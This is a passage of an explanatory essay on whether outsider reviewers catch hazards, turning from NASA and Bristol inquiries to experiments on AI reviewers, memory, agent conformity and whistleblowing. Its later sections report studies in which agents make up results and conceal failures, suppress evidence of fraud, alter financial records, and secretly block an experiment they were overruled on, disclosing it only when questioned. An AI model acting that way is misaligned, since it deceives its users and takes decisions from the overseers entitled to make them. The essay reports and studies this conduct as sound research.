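Cook's memo looks like a more obvious warning today than it was, because readers know that the shuttle exploded. In his second memo, written after the accident, he also listed possible cracks in the booster casings and problems with the ports used for leak tests. If one of those had been the cause, people would now quote that line instead. Feynman recognized this difficulty during the hearing. When Mulloy began to describe tests done since the accident, Feynman replied that he wanted to know only what NASA had understood beforehand. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry declined to tidy up its account of who had told whom, because that would "impose order which did not exist at the time".

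Inquiries and accident studies also select their cases by outcome, which can make speaking up look useless even when it works well. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 flights on which something dangerous happens, somebody speaks up on 99,900, and 0.17 per cent of these crash. Everyone stays silent on the other 100, and 2 per cent of these crash. That gives 170 crashes with a warning and 2 without, the same split as in the cockpit recordings, even though silence made a crash nearly 12 times as likely. Noort and his co-authors acknowledge that they had no recordings of normal flights or close calls, which airlines guard carefully.

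Accident inquiries also miss newcomers whose warnings worked, because there is no accident to investigate. If Mann had persuaded NASA to ground the shuttle and redesign the joint, there would have been no accident and no commission, and Cook might have been remembered as the analyst who delayed the agency by a year over minor charring. Newcomers who never spoke up are mostly missing too. A few at Bristol are on record because a professor in Southampton wrote in 1991 that young anaesthetists from the hospital had come to him with their concerns.

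The most important gap is that no one has counted the warnings that were wrong. Rogers asked NASA's acting head, William Graham, whether the agency had many other memos like Cook's that pointed out risks. Graham said that it did, and that such self-criticism was one of NASA's strengths. Mann's decision to check with the engineers and move on was an ordinary way to handle such a memo if one in a hundred described a fatal flaw, but reckless if one in five did. To find out the rate, an organization would have to log every warning over several ordinary years, note how long the person who gave it had worked there, and have someone outside the department involved check later which warnings were right.

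## Experiments on whether a language model can review work as an outsider

An experimenter can give one copy of a language model the whole history of a piece of work and another copy only the result. Both copies have the same training, but only one has seen how the work was done. The hazard experiments on people never made that comparison. It is close to making a nurse forget her ward but keep her medical training, which nobody can do. If familiarity alone makes a reviewer miss things, the copy without the history should find more problems.

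Developers can try to create an outside reviewer in four ways. They can start a new session that contains only the finished product, give a reviewer the written standard but not the local precedents, use a model from another family, or limit an agent's memory and clear it periodically.

### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears in their own text. The experiment placed the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model carry on. The tests ranged from 286 trivial questions, such as 1 + 1, to 448 harder maths problems containing mistakes that language models had really made. The *blind spot* is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

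blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error, but only 28 per cent of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average across 14 open models was 64.5 per cent. None of the 14 was a *reasoning model*, which writes out its working at length before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

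Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models corrected the same errors when they appeared in the user's text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89 per cent. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show anyone stopping to correct a mistake. Another, simpler reason may be that a user's message prompts a model to respond, but nothing prompts it to check a reply it is halfway through writing.

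Tests with planted errors make this problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's text. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. A planted error is often one that the model would not have made. Many of its natural errors probably come from gaps in its knowledge, which remain when the text is attributed to someone else.

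Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models for explicit judgements. In one test, a model wrote a patch for a real software problem and rated how likely the patch was to be correct, and the researchers then checked the patch by running the software's tests. When the model rated the patch in a new context, a working patch outscored a broken one in about 99 of 100 comparisons. This fell to 92 when the model rated the patch later in the same conversation, and to 89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The ratings of broken patches rose the most. In another test, models had written insecure code because of malicious instructions hidden in the files. They were up to five times as likely to approve this code when they rated it as their own work.

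Telling a model who had written a patch hardly changed its rating, and the bias was much weaker when the patch in its conversation came from another model. Developers may therefore tell a model that it is reviewing its own work, as long as the review takes place outside the conversation that produced the work. They can miss the bias if they test a reviewer only on stored examples that it didn't write.

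### A fresh session that sees only the product

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this remedy on a wider range of work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed the items in four ways.

| Review by the same model | Planted errors found | False alarms per piece |
|---|---|---|
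| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 4.2 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 4.4 |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 3.2 |
| Fresh session, product only | 27.1% | 3.1 |

The fresh session with only the product found no more errors than a single review in the old session, but it raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. On a score that combines detection with accuracy, it clearly beat a second review in the old session, but its lead over a single review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper reported a clear lead over the single review too, but the lead was no longer clear after Song averaged all the runs and excluded one whose findings appeared almost word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

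Song is the only author, and the work has not been peer reviewed. The automatic scoring also counted real defects as false alarms if nobody had planted them. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a second look always helps. The second review in the same session did worse than the fresh one, so a developer who wants another review should open a new session for it.

A fresh session may find so little extra because it uses the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that hold a language model's knowledge and habits. A conversation adds text to the context window but doesn't change the weights. Opening a new session therefore removes only the earlier plan, the arguments for it and any approval the model gave. If training left the model with a wrong idea of how a software function behaves, every new session will repeat the mistake.

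Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much this matters. They studied 37 models on nine sets of problems in maths, logic and general knowledge. One model solved a problem, and a second model, or the same one again, received only the problem and the answer and had to accept or reject it. They then calculated

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

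Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right. If a reviewer accepts 55 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones, 61 per cent of what it accepts is right, a gain of one point. If it accepts 50 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, 77 per cent is right, a gain of 17 points, even though it rejects more right answers.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, and more accurate models did not gain more. The strongest families may already do much of this checking while they solve the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of the Qwen3 family's answers, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for two older families. The gain was larger for maths and logic than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it. Many safety questions are more like factual questions. For example, a reviewer can't work out by reasoning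 alone that a valve is the wrong model.

### A reviewer that has the standard but not the precedents

A record of past decisions can mislead a reviewer even when every decision in it was right. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that serve as the last check before another system deletes a file, pays a refund or removes a software package. Each model handled a queue of ten requests. The seventh always involved an off-limits item, such as a file under a *legal hold*, an order to keep it as possible evidence. The third involved either an ordinary item or a look-alike, which had carried the same kind of restriction until someone with authority lifted it.

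All 13 models tested let the forbidden item through more often after the look-alike than after an ordinary item, although for two of them the increase could be chance. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was the worst affected, rising from 5 per cent of runs to 53 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 1 of 192 runs to 45 of 192. These figures come from the settings that affected each model most, so typical effects are probably smaller.

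The researchers then edited the history so that the model had refused the look-alike instead of releasing it. This made the model more likely to refuse the forbidden item as well. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. When asked for a verdict before acting, most of the models called the forbidden item allowed, so the failure was in judging the item rather than in reporting a known violation. A single precedent was enough, and three more added little, whereas Vance's students grew careless gradually.

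Tian and colleagues report that it helps to remove the precedents by judging each release again in a clean context, though this requires an extra call to the model. Writing each item's current status beside it removed at least 87 per cent of the effect in every model they tested, and generally worked better than restating the rule. A reviewer therefore needs to know both what the rule says and whether it applies to the item under review.

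*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up to the fresh-session study, gives some evidence on how much background a reviewer should have. Three other models reviewed the same 30 pieces, with or without the original request. GPT-5.4 found 38 per cent of the planted errors with the request and 40 per cent without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25 and 29 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20 and 24 per cent. The differences are small and Song didn't test them for significance, but all three models found more errors without the request, as Claude did. Perhaps a reviewer that has the request checks whether the work meets it and looks less for other faults. This is only indirect evidence about giving a reviewer a rulebook, because a customer's request is not a safety standard.

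A reviewer that relies on the written standard can also apply it more literally than the people who wrote it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 real claims, each with a fixed set of evidence. A small Qwen model got 186 verdicts right, but a model three times its size from the same family got only 156 right, mainly because it answered more often that there was not enough information.

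One claim named two men who had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. The larger one did not, because the instructions required evidence for the whole claim. The researchers had developed those instructions with the smaller model, so better wording might eliminate the difference between the models. Still, many people would want an outsider to read strictly, and here doing so led to many unnecessary objections.

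### A reviewer from another model family

A reviewer with different weights might have different gaps in its knowledge. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the gain was largest when the reviewer came from another model family. The more the two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a second set of 349 models, where wrong answers were less likely to match by chance, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company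 agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that using a reviewing model from another company may help less as models improve.

The same problem appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It reports a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Agreement among the three models therefore gives a developer weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers would.

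Reviewing finished work may leave more room for differences. In Song's second study, one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (57 per cent), compared with 64 (43 per cent) for two fresh Claude reviews. But this pairing was among the best of several runs. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models.

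The two reviewers missed more of the same errors than independent reviewers would have. Claude alone found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 alone found 64, and together they found 85. By the earlier calculation for two human reviewers, they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. The mixed pair was still useful, because each model found errors that the other missed. Which reviewer did best also depended on the type of work. Claude's fresh sessions scored best on code, while all three outside models did better than Claude on the tutorials.

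The fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues suggests that choosing a reviewer from a different model family does not necessarily make its errors more independent. The larger Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size were both wrong on 124 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The larger and smaller Qwen models made less similar errors. The researchers also built a procedure in which some models proposed findings from the evidence and an auditor model checked them without seeing which side they were meant to support. Replacing the larger Qwen auditor with Gemma did not make the results more independent of the larger Qwen model's own verdicts.

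The larger Qwen model improved most when the smaller Qwen model audited it. The smaller model was more likely to reach a verdict, so it corrected some of the larger model's unnecessary refusals. Together they got 186 claims right, but the smaller model got just as many right on its own.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues found that similarity between solutions predicts how many errors a reviewer lets through, and a different model family is only a rough sign of dissimilarity. Instead of choosing a reviewer by family, a developer could test candidates on work with known errors and pick one that finds errors the current reviewer misses. The candidate's false alarms would matter too, because a less accurate reviewer would also judge the work differently.

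### Memory that is limited or cleared

An agent that keeps notes can build up habits over months, as an employee does. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied office assistants and agents with access to a user's files. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores one diabetic patient's records and later includes them in a reply to another diabetic patient. In another, an agent saves a note on how it checks a computer service and later exposes passwords by following the note, with no attacker involved.

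To measure the effect of memory, the researchers saved an agent's memory at several points and gave it the same test requests each time, since a rise in violations over time might only mean that the work had become riskier. When they ran an agent through an Enron mailbox from the period before the company's collapse, violations increased over time whether or not it had a memory. With the requests held constant, agents with memory still broke more rules than an agent without it, and the rate tended to rise as memory grew. The memory's contents mattered more than the order in which they had accumulated.

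The researchers blamed memory for a violation only if the agent without memory handled the same request safely. This doesn't count the violations that memory prevented, so it can't measure memory's net effect. They suggest that routine notes about settings and services make it seem normal to handle material close to passwords, which is similar to normalization of deviance.

Clearing the memory removes such notes, but it also removes the record of past refusals. Tian and colleagues sent the same forbidden request ten times, each time in a new session. With the misleading precedent in the queue, the worst affected model let the item through at least once in about three of every four cases. Even a model that wrongly approves a request only 5 per cent of the time has a 51 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of approving it at least once in 14 independent attempts. A log of refusals kept outside the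 model's memory would let the system block repeated requests.

A developer could filter the memory instead of clearing it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved notes before the agent replies, and it caught 97 to 98 per cent of the memory-related violations in their tests. Such a filter could still be a nuisance if it also removes many harmless notes.

All this concerns agents' own actions. There seems to be no direct test of whether an agent with months of memory flags fewer hazards in other people's work than the same model without it. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a related problem with long transcripts, in which two of seven monitoring models that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, but length is not the same as familiarity. To test the effect of familiarity, a researcher could use the method of saving memory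 at intervals, show each saved version the same set of planted hazards and sound exceptions, and record which ones it flags.

### A local exception that looks like a violation

Suppose a company forbids deleting files under legal hold. An agent clearing old storage proposes to delete two files, one of invoices and one of contracts, both tagged "legal hold". The legal department lifted the hold on the invoices in March and recorded this in its register, but nobody removed the tag. The hold on the contracts is still active. A good reviewer would object only to deleting the contracts.

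The table gives the likely reports, judging from the experiments. It assumes that each reviewer sees the list of files with their tags.

| Reviewer | Invoices (hold lifted) | Contracts (hold active) |
|---|---|---|
| Session that has already approved the invoices | Passes them | May pass them by analogy |
| Fresh session with only the list | Probably flags them | Probably flags them |
| Reviewer with the written rule but no precedents | Flags them | Flags them |
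| Another model family with the written rule | Flags them | Flags them |
| Agent whose memory has just been cleared | Flags them again | Flags them |
| Reviewer with the rule and each file's register entry | Passes them | Flags them |

All four outsider designs are likely to catch the contracts and to raise a false alarm about the invoices. Using a model from a different family doesn't help with the invoices, because no model was trained on what this legal department did in March. Limited memory might help, depending on which notes are kept. The note "Legal lifted the hold on the invoices on 3 March" would be useful, but "Legal-hold tags here are usually out of date" would lead every later session to ignore the tag.

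The more sound exceptions there are, the more time people spend on false alarms. If 50 files carry the tag and the legal department has lifted the hold on 45, a reviewer without the register flags all 50 and is right about five. At ten minutes a file, checking them takes more than eight hours. After a few weeks, the company may tell the reviewer to ignore the tags, and the reviewer would then miss the five files still on hold.

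Similar false alarms occurred in the second study by Song. An automatic count attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that a tool or feature did not exist, often because the tool or feature was specific to the model that had produced the work. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field study at the Swedish company WirelessCar, found that developers worried about false positives and about whether they could trust LLM reviews. The researchers' review tool looked up relevant background to try to address these problems.

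The company in the example could have the reviewer list its objections before showing it the register entries for the files it flagged. The reviewer would withdraw an objection only if an entry named that exact file. That way, the precedents in the register can't influence what the reviewer looks for, and people have to check only the objections that remain.

A register can also record a bad exception. NASA had a signed waiver for the shuttle's O-rings, and a reviewer that withdrew every objection covered by a waiver would have passed the boosters. It would be safer for the reviewer to list each exception it accepts, with who approved it, when and why, so that somebody can still question the approval.

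## Experiments on whether language-model agents voice their disagreement

A model that reviews finished work in a fresh session works alone and is asked for objections. In a group, agents see one another's answers, and an agent that has found a fault may state the majority's view instead of reporting it. To measure this silence, an experimenter has to know what the agent would otherwise have answered. She can ask it the same question twice, once for the group to see and once in a separate query, where she promises to show the reply to nobody. Or she can read the model's internal activity as it answers.

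Language models often change their answers when asked again, even without any pressure from others. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions, then asked each copy again about the questions on which the five disagreed. The copies changed 47 per cent of their answers after seeing what the others had chosen, but they also changed 37 per cent when asked to reconsider without seeing the others' choices. Of the answers that stayed the same in that control, 29 per cent switched to a peer's answer when the copy could see its peers' choices. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. A private answer that differs from the public one is therefore only partial evidence that a model was silent about its disagreement.

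### A premise the agent represents but does not state

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside four open models as they gave in to a unanimous majority. Their questions took two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, a model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid. Ni and Zou call the intermediate answer, here Spain, the *bridge*, and nobody in the conversation mentions it. The model first answered alone. If it was right, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

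Ni and Zou used the *Jacobian lens*, a method that turns a model's internal state into a ranking of the words it is poised to produce, at the point where the second answer begins. They measured how often the bridge ranked in the top 100, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000 word pieces, and subtracted the figure for an unrelated entity of the same kind. A score of zero means the bridge ranked in the top 100 just as often as the unrelated entity.

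They looked for the bridge because an attempt to read the answer itself had failed. In that test, a coordinator told agents to report a particular multiple-choice letter whatever their own answer was. The reading ranked the agent's own letter first in none of the 1,000 cases.

The transcript also still contained the model's first answer, so the model could have inferred Spain from "Madrid". Ni and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with the first answer replaced by "(answer submitted)". The table gives the share of questions on which each model gave in, and its bridge score on those questions.

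| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When the first answer was visible, three of the models often still represented its premise while stating the majority's answer, and all four did so when the first answer was hidden. A model can therefore work out the premise of the right answer from the question alone and still state a different answer.

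Llama's score of 0.03 with its first answer in view is too small to matter, but it doesn't show that the peers had really persuaded it. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a wrong bridge regardless of what they believed, Llama and two of the other models also scored close to zero, although nobody had given them a reason to change their minds. So a low score doesn't show that an agent has abandoned its premise, though a high score is still informative.

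Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a premise without believing it. On average, the agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind their peers' wrong answer, which makes it harder to claim that they held a hidden conviction. Ni and Zou also tested whether the original premise could still affect the answer by pushing the models' internal states towards it. This restored the original answer in 41 per cent of cases in the smaller Qwen model and 19 per cent in the larger one, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they pushed towards an unrelated bridge. The Qwen figures are for the strength of push that worked best, and pushing had no effect in Gemma or Llama. When three copies of a model debated freely, votes based on their internal states were no more accurate in the first round than their stated answers.

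The most practical result may be that Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89 per cent of questions when its own earlier answer was hidden, but on only 8 per cent when it was visible. A developer who clears an agent's context between rounds of a discussion to keep its view fresh may also remove an objection the agent has already made. Llama gave in less when its earlier answer was hidden, so the developer would have to test the particular model.

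### When withheld dissent keeps a group wrong

If agents withhold disagreement, a discussion may do no better than a vote. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the majority of the five copies was right on 77.35 per cent of questions after each had reconsidered alone. It was right equally often after they had read one another's full reasoning, which took 57 per cent more text. Other studies have found that discussion helps. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, offer a mathematical model that could explain both results. It has three main quantities:

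- The withholding rate, c, is the chance that an agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer.
- *Internalization*, a, is the chance that an agent that does so also adopts that answer privately.
- *Net correction*, g, is how much more often agents that see disagreement move from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Net correction has two parts. Let ρ be the chance that an agent reconsiders when everyone it can see disagrees with it, and r the chance that it then settles on the right answer. Then

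g = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1).

Suppose that nearly everyone in a large group is wrong and a few agents are right. Each of the few faces a wrong majority. It withholds with probability c and then loses its right answer with probability a, so the expected loss is ca. With probability 1 − c it speaks. Its statement is one of several that each listener sees, and across all its listeners it brings ρr agents round on average. But the speaker, surrounded by disagreement, has a chance of ρ(1 − r) of talking itself out of the right answer. The expected gain from speaking is therefore (1 − c)g, and each round multiplies the number of right agents by

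1 − ca + (1 − c)g.

The minority grows if this factor is above 1, which happens when c is below the critical rate

c* = g ÷ (g + a).

For example, if every agent reconsiders when all the others disagree (ρ = 1), and 80 per cent of those agents settle on the right answer, then g is 0.6. If a is 0.5, the critical rate c* is about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.4, the factor is 1 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 1.16, so a minority of 5 in every 100 grows to about 8 after three rounds. At a rate of 0.7, the factor is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, and the same minority shrinks to about 3. The formula describes only small minorities, so a group above the critical rate can still end up right if enough of its members start out right.

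If agents never internalize what they say, a is zero and c* is 1, so the right minority still grows as long as somebody occasionally speaks. Silence does lasting damage when people or agents come to believe what they have been saying, such as when a newcomer repeats "that alarm always goes off" until it no longer worries her. If g is zero or less, honesty can't correct the group, because agents that reconsider are no more likely to end up right. The threshold also applies only when each agent sees at least three others. If an agent sees only one other, a single right statement is already the majority.

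### What instructions changed, and why voiced dissent still failed

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models. In the main task, five copies of a model acted as a hiring panel. All five read a briefing with three points in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Each copy also had private notes that, when pooled, put the stronger candidate ahead. In each of three rounds, every copy publicly recommended a candidate, could share one note, and gave its private choice in response to a separate query.

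Some panels read an instruction to answer honestly, which told them that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". Others read that the team valued agreement and would judge them partly on cohesion. A third set received neither instruction. Agents withheld their disagreement least when told to be honest and most when told to be cohesive. Discussion improved the panels' decisions less as withholding rose further above the critical rate. A few sentences of instruction changed how often agents spoke up, much as medical students in the operating theatre challenged a surgeon more often after he had told them that their opinion was important.

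The strength of an agent's evidence mattered about as much as the instruction. Agents withheld least on a task in which each private clue ruled out one of the options, and most on a medical task in which even the crucial clue was weak compared with what everyone already knew. A person who finds a locked fire exit has strong evidence, while one who has a bad feeling about a valve has weak evidence.

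The models that reason before answering withheld less than the others, but their panels remained above the critical rate under all three instructions because these models often adopted the majority's answer privately as well, which lowers the threshold. In the worked example, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers c* from 0.55 to 0.4, so a group with a withholding rate of 0.4 no longer recovers. The reasoning models also tended to share the notes that supported their own choice and leave out those that pointed to the right one, so a panel could hear an honest dissenter and still lack the evidence to see that the dissenter was right. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. When Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off, or in one case down to its lowest setting, all six models they tried this on gained more from discussion.

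The word "withholding" exaggerates how much these models concealed. The count includes every round in which an agent publicly joined a majority it had privately disagreed with the round before, even if its private answer had changed too. In most of these rounds, the reasoning models' private answers matched the majority's and the shared evidence supported it, so those agents seem to have been persuaded, though wrongly, rather than to have kept quiet about a disagreement.

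A follow-up experiment supports this. Mansuri and colleagues replaced each agent's public answer with its private one, so that no agent could withhold its view. Of four models, only GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion. The other three did not because their public answers already matched their private ones. When the researchers instead made every agent state the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost vanished. Withholding disagreement can therefore remove most of the benefit of discussion, but telling agents to speak up helps only if they have been holding something back. The reasoning models mostly failed earlier, when judging which candidate was better.

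The mathematical model also underestimated how often panels recovered from a wrong start, because it does not account for newly shared notes changing anyone's mind. The link between withholding and the benefit of discussion was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks.

### One ally is not enough

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judging the length of lines went along with a unanimous wrong majority about 32 per cent of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they did so only about 5.5 per cent of the time. Nemeth contrasts this effect of a sincere dissenter with the weaker effect of a devil's advocate. The effect is one reason to put a newcomer in a group that has stopped questioning itself.

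Language models do not respond in the same way. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on questions that each had answered correctly alone, this time showing them the answers of seven scripted peers. The models gave in 13.3 per cent of the time when all seven peers were wrong and 14.1 per cent of the time when one was right, which is not a significant difference.

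Large and small models responded differently to an ally, which the average doesn't show. The four largest gave in 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points less often with an ally, while five of the smaller ones gave in more often. The two smallest models still gave in 25 per cent of the time with two allies, but only 3.5 per cent with four, when the right answers outnumbered the wrong ones. They seem to follow whichever answer has more votes, whereas a person needs only a sign that disagreement is possible. The results of Hao and colleagues look similar. With four peers, GPT-4o was right 14 per cent of the time when one peer was right, 61 per cent when two were, and 89 per cent when three were.

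An ally who seems to be an outsider can even make a model more likely to give in to a wrong majority. Soffer and colleagues told models that they and their peers belonged to groups, such as AI assistants and humans, or an arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green. Models gave in to a wrong majority from their own group 16.7 per cent of the time, and this rose to 21.4 per cent when one peer from the other group gave the right answer. The increase was smallest, from 17.4 to 20.0 per cent, when the outsider was a human among AI assistants. The effect was larger when the labels claimed safety credentials. Models that shared such a credential with the wrong majority gave in 23.5 per cent of the time, and 35.8 per cent of the time when a peer without one gave the right answer.

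This resembles the resistance that Hornsey's newcomers met when they seemed loyal to another group, except that the models were reacting to a single line of text. It is a problem for any plan to add an outside reviewer, human or machine, to a discussion among agents. Agents may form groups without developers assigning them, since the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 named themselves "the swarm". Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's, much as two human reviewers should make separate lists.

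Asking the models to explain their reasoning halved the rate at which they gave in, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, and removed most of the effects of group labels. In the hiring-panel experiment, reasoning made discussion less useful, probably because the tasks were different. Soffer and colleagues used only questions that the model could solve alone, so working through a question again could expose the majority's mistake. Most members of the hiring panel could not reach the right answer from the information they had, and careful reasoning about misleading evidence led them to the wrong candidate. All 12 models in the ally experiment were fairly small or old, so the rates may be different in the agents that companies use now.

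### Reporting wrongdoing

Disagreeing with other agents about a fact is a mild form of prohibitive voice. It is harder to tell a user that his own conduct is the problem, or to report it to someone else. Agents are not always candid with users even about their own work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on 200 tasks with obstacles. When the agents couldn't complete a task, they often guessed, made up a result or quietly switched to another source, then returned a confident answer with no warning.

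Some agents also help hide other people's misconduct. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) put 16 models in a scenario where a company's interests conflicted with the law, and most suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to protect the company's profits.

A model that finds evidence of serious harm may respond in several ways. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, researchers asked a model to improve a Myanmar company's email to potential investors. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client used the product to watch and target the population. The model sometimes added this concern to the email, which would have warned the investors, but at other times it refused the task or just polished the text, which would not have.

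A model's responses can vary just as widely when the user is the wrongdoer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated a founder who was closing his company and asked an AI agent to send investors notices of how much money was left. The figure he gave left out $35,000 that had gone to his personal account, and the company's lawyer had told him to send nothing until she approved it. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices, explained away an investor's question and removed the payment from the records, though it refused to falsify the board's minutes. In another, it recognized that the figure was misleading and refused to send it. In a third, it sent the notices, found stronger evidence, told the lawyer, and warned investors after the founder ordered it to stop.

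Lynch and colleagues also simulated an agent at an AI company that had twice objected to an experiment. The project lead had then overruled it and restricted its right to post. Each of 12 models played this agent 20 times. Depending on the model, the agent blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team in 2 to 13 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly blocked or changed the experiment in 11 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one. In one of the secret cases, Gemini told the team what it had done only after the project lead asked directly whether the experiment had used the approved files. Asking direct questions may therefore reveal actions that an agent's own summary omits.

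These rates are weak evidence of how often agents would do the same in real work. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Twenty runs are also too few to rank the models. Still, the experiments show that people should not treat refusing, reporting and intervening as the same behaviour. An agent that refuses leaves the decision with the user, and one that reports passes it to someone else, but one that changes an experiment makes the decision itself.

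### The danger of false accusations

All these scenarios contain real wrongdoing, so an agent that reported everyone would do well on them. SnitchBench, a benchmark from 2025, counted attempts to contact government agencies or the media. The programmer Simon Willison tried it and published one model's report, which accused a drug company of hiding at least 12 deaths and planning to destroy the evidence. The model presented the contents of the files as established findings. If the files had been a training exercise or a forgery, it could have written much the same report about innocent people.

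No one seems to have published a measurement of how often agents make false accusations. Even a low rate could be serious, because most files contain no evidence of crime. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents review the records of 10,000 companies, 10 of which are committing fraud. If the agents report 9 of the 10 fraudulent companies and only 1 per cent of the honest ones, they make 9 correct accusations and about 100 false ones, so about one accusation in twelve is correct.

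To measure the rate, researchers could pair each scenario with a nearly identical innocent version. In the founder's case, the $35,000 might be a consulting fee that the board had approved in a document the agent hadn't opened. A good agent would look for the approval before accusing anyone, just as a good reviewer would check whether the legal department had lifted a hold. By counting reports in both versions, researchers could learn whether an instruction to speak up makes an agent better at recognizing fraud (a change in sensitivity) or only more willing to accuse (a change in criterion).

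*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI agents could become useful whistleblowers because they can read files, messages and logs that might contain evidence of misconduct. It also says that developers have so far treated whistleblowing as unwanted behaviour, and have not trained agents to match their reports to the strength of the evidence. Researchers have not settled what an agent should do, either. *I must delete the evidence* points out that a 2025 study by OpenAI and the research organization Apollo tested whether agents would secretly report crimes to the authorities, without specifying which response was correct.

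The harm a mistaken report does depends partly on who receives it. When GPT-5.5 told the lawyer about the founder's payment, the lawyer, whose job was to check the figure, could have dismissed a false alarm in minutes. The investors it messaged had no such role, and if the payment had been legitimate, no correction could have fully undone the damage to the founder's reputation. A company that wants its agents to speak up could name a person outside the task to receive their concerns. That person would need the authority to act and, as Bristol's experience with Wisheart suggests, should not be the one the concern is about.

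## AI agents in use: what they report and whether people act on it

Software projects offer the best evidence on whether people act on an AI reviewer's warnings, because many keep a public record of both the warning and what then happened to the code. On GitHub, a website where people develop software together, programmers propose changes to a project by submitting a *pull request*. Reviewers comment on particular lines before anyone merges the changes. Several companies now offer AI agents that write these comments. Like an experienced newcomer, an AI reviewer is skilled at programming but may have little information about the project.

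### How often developers act on AI comments

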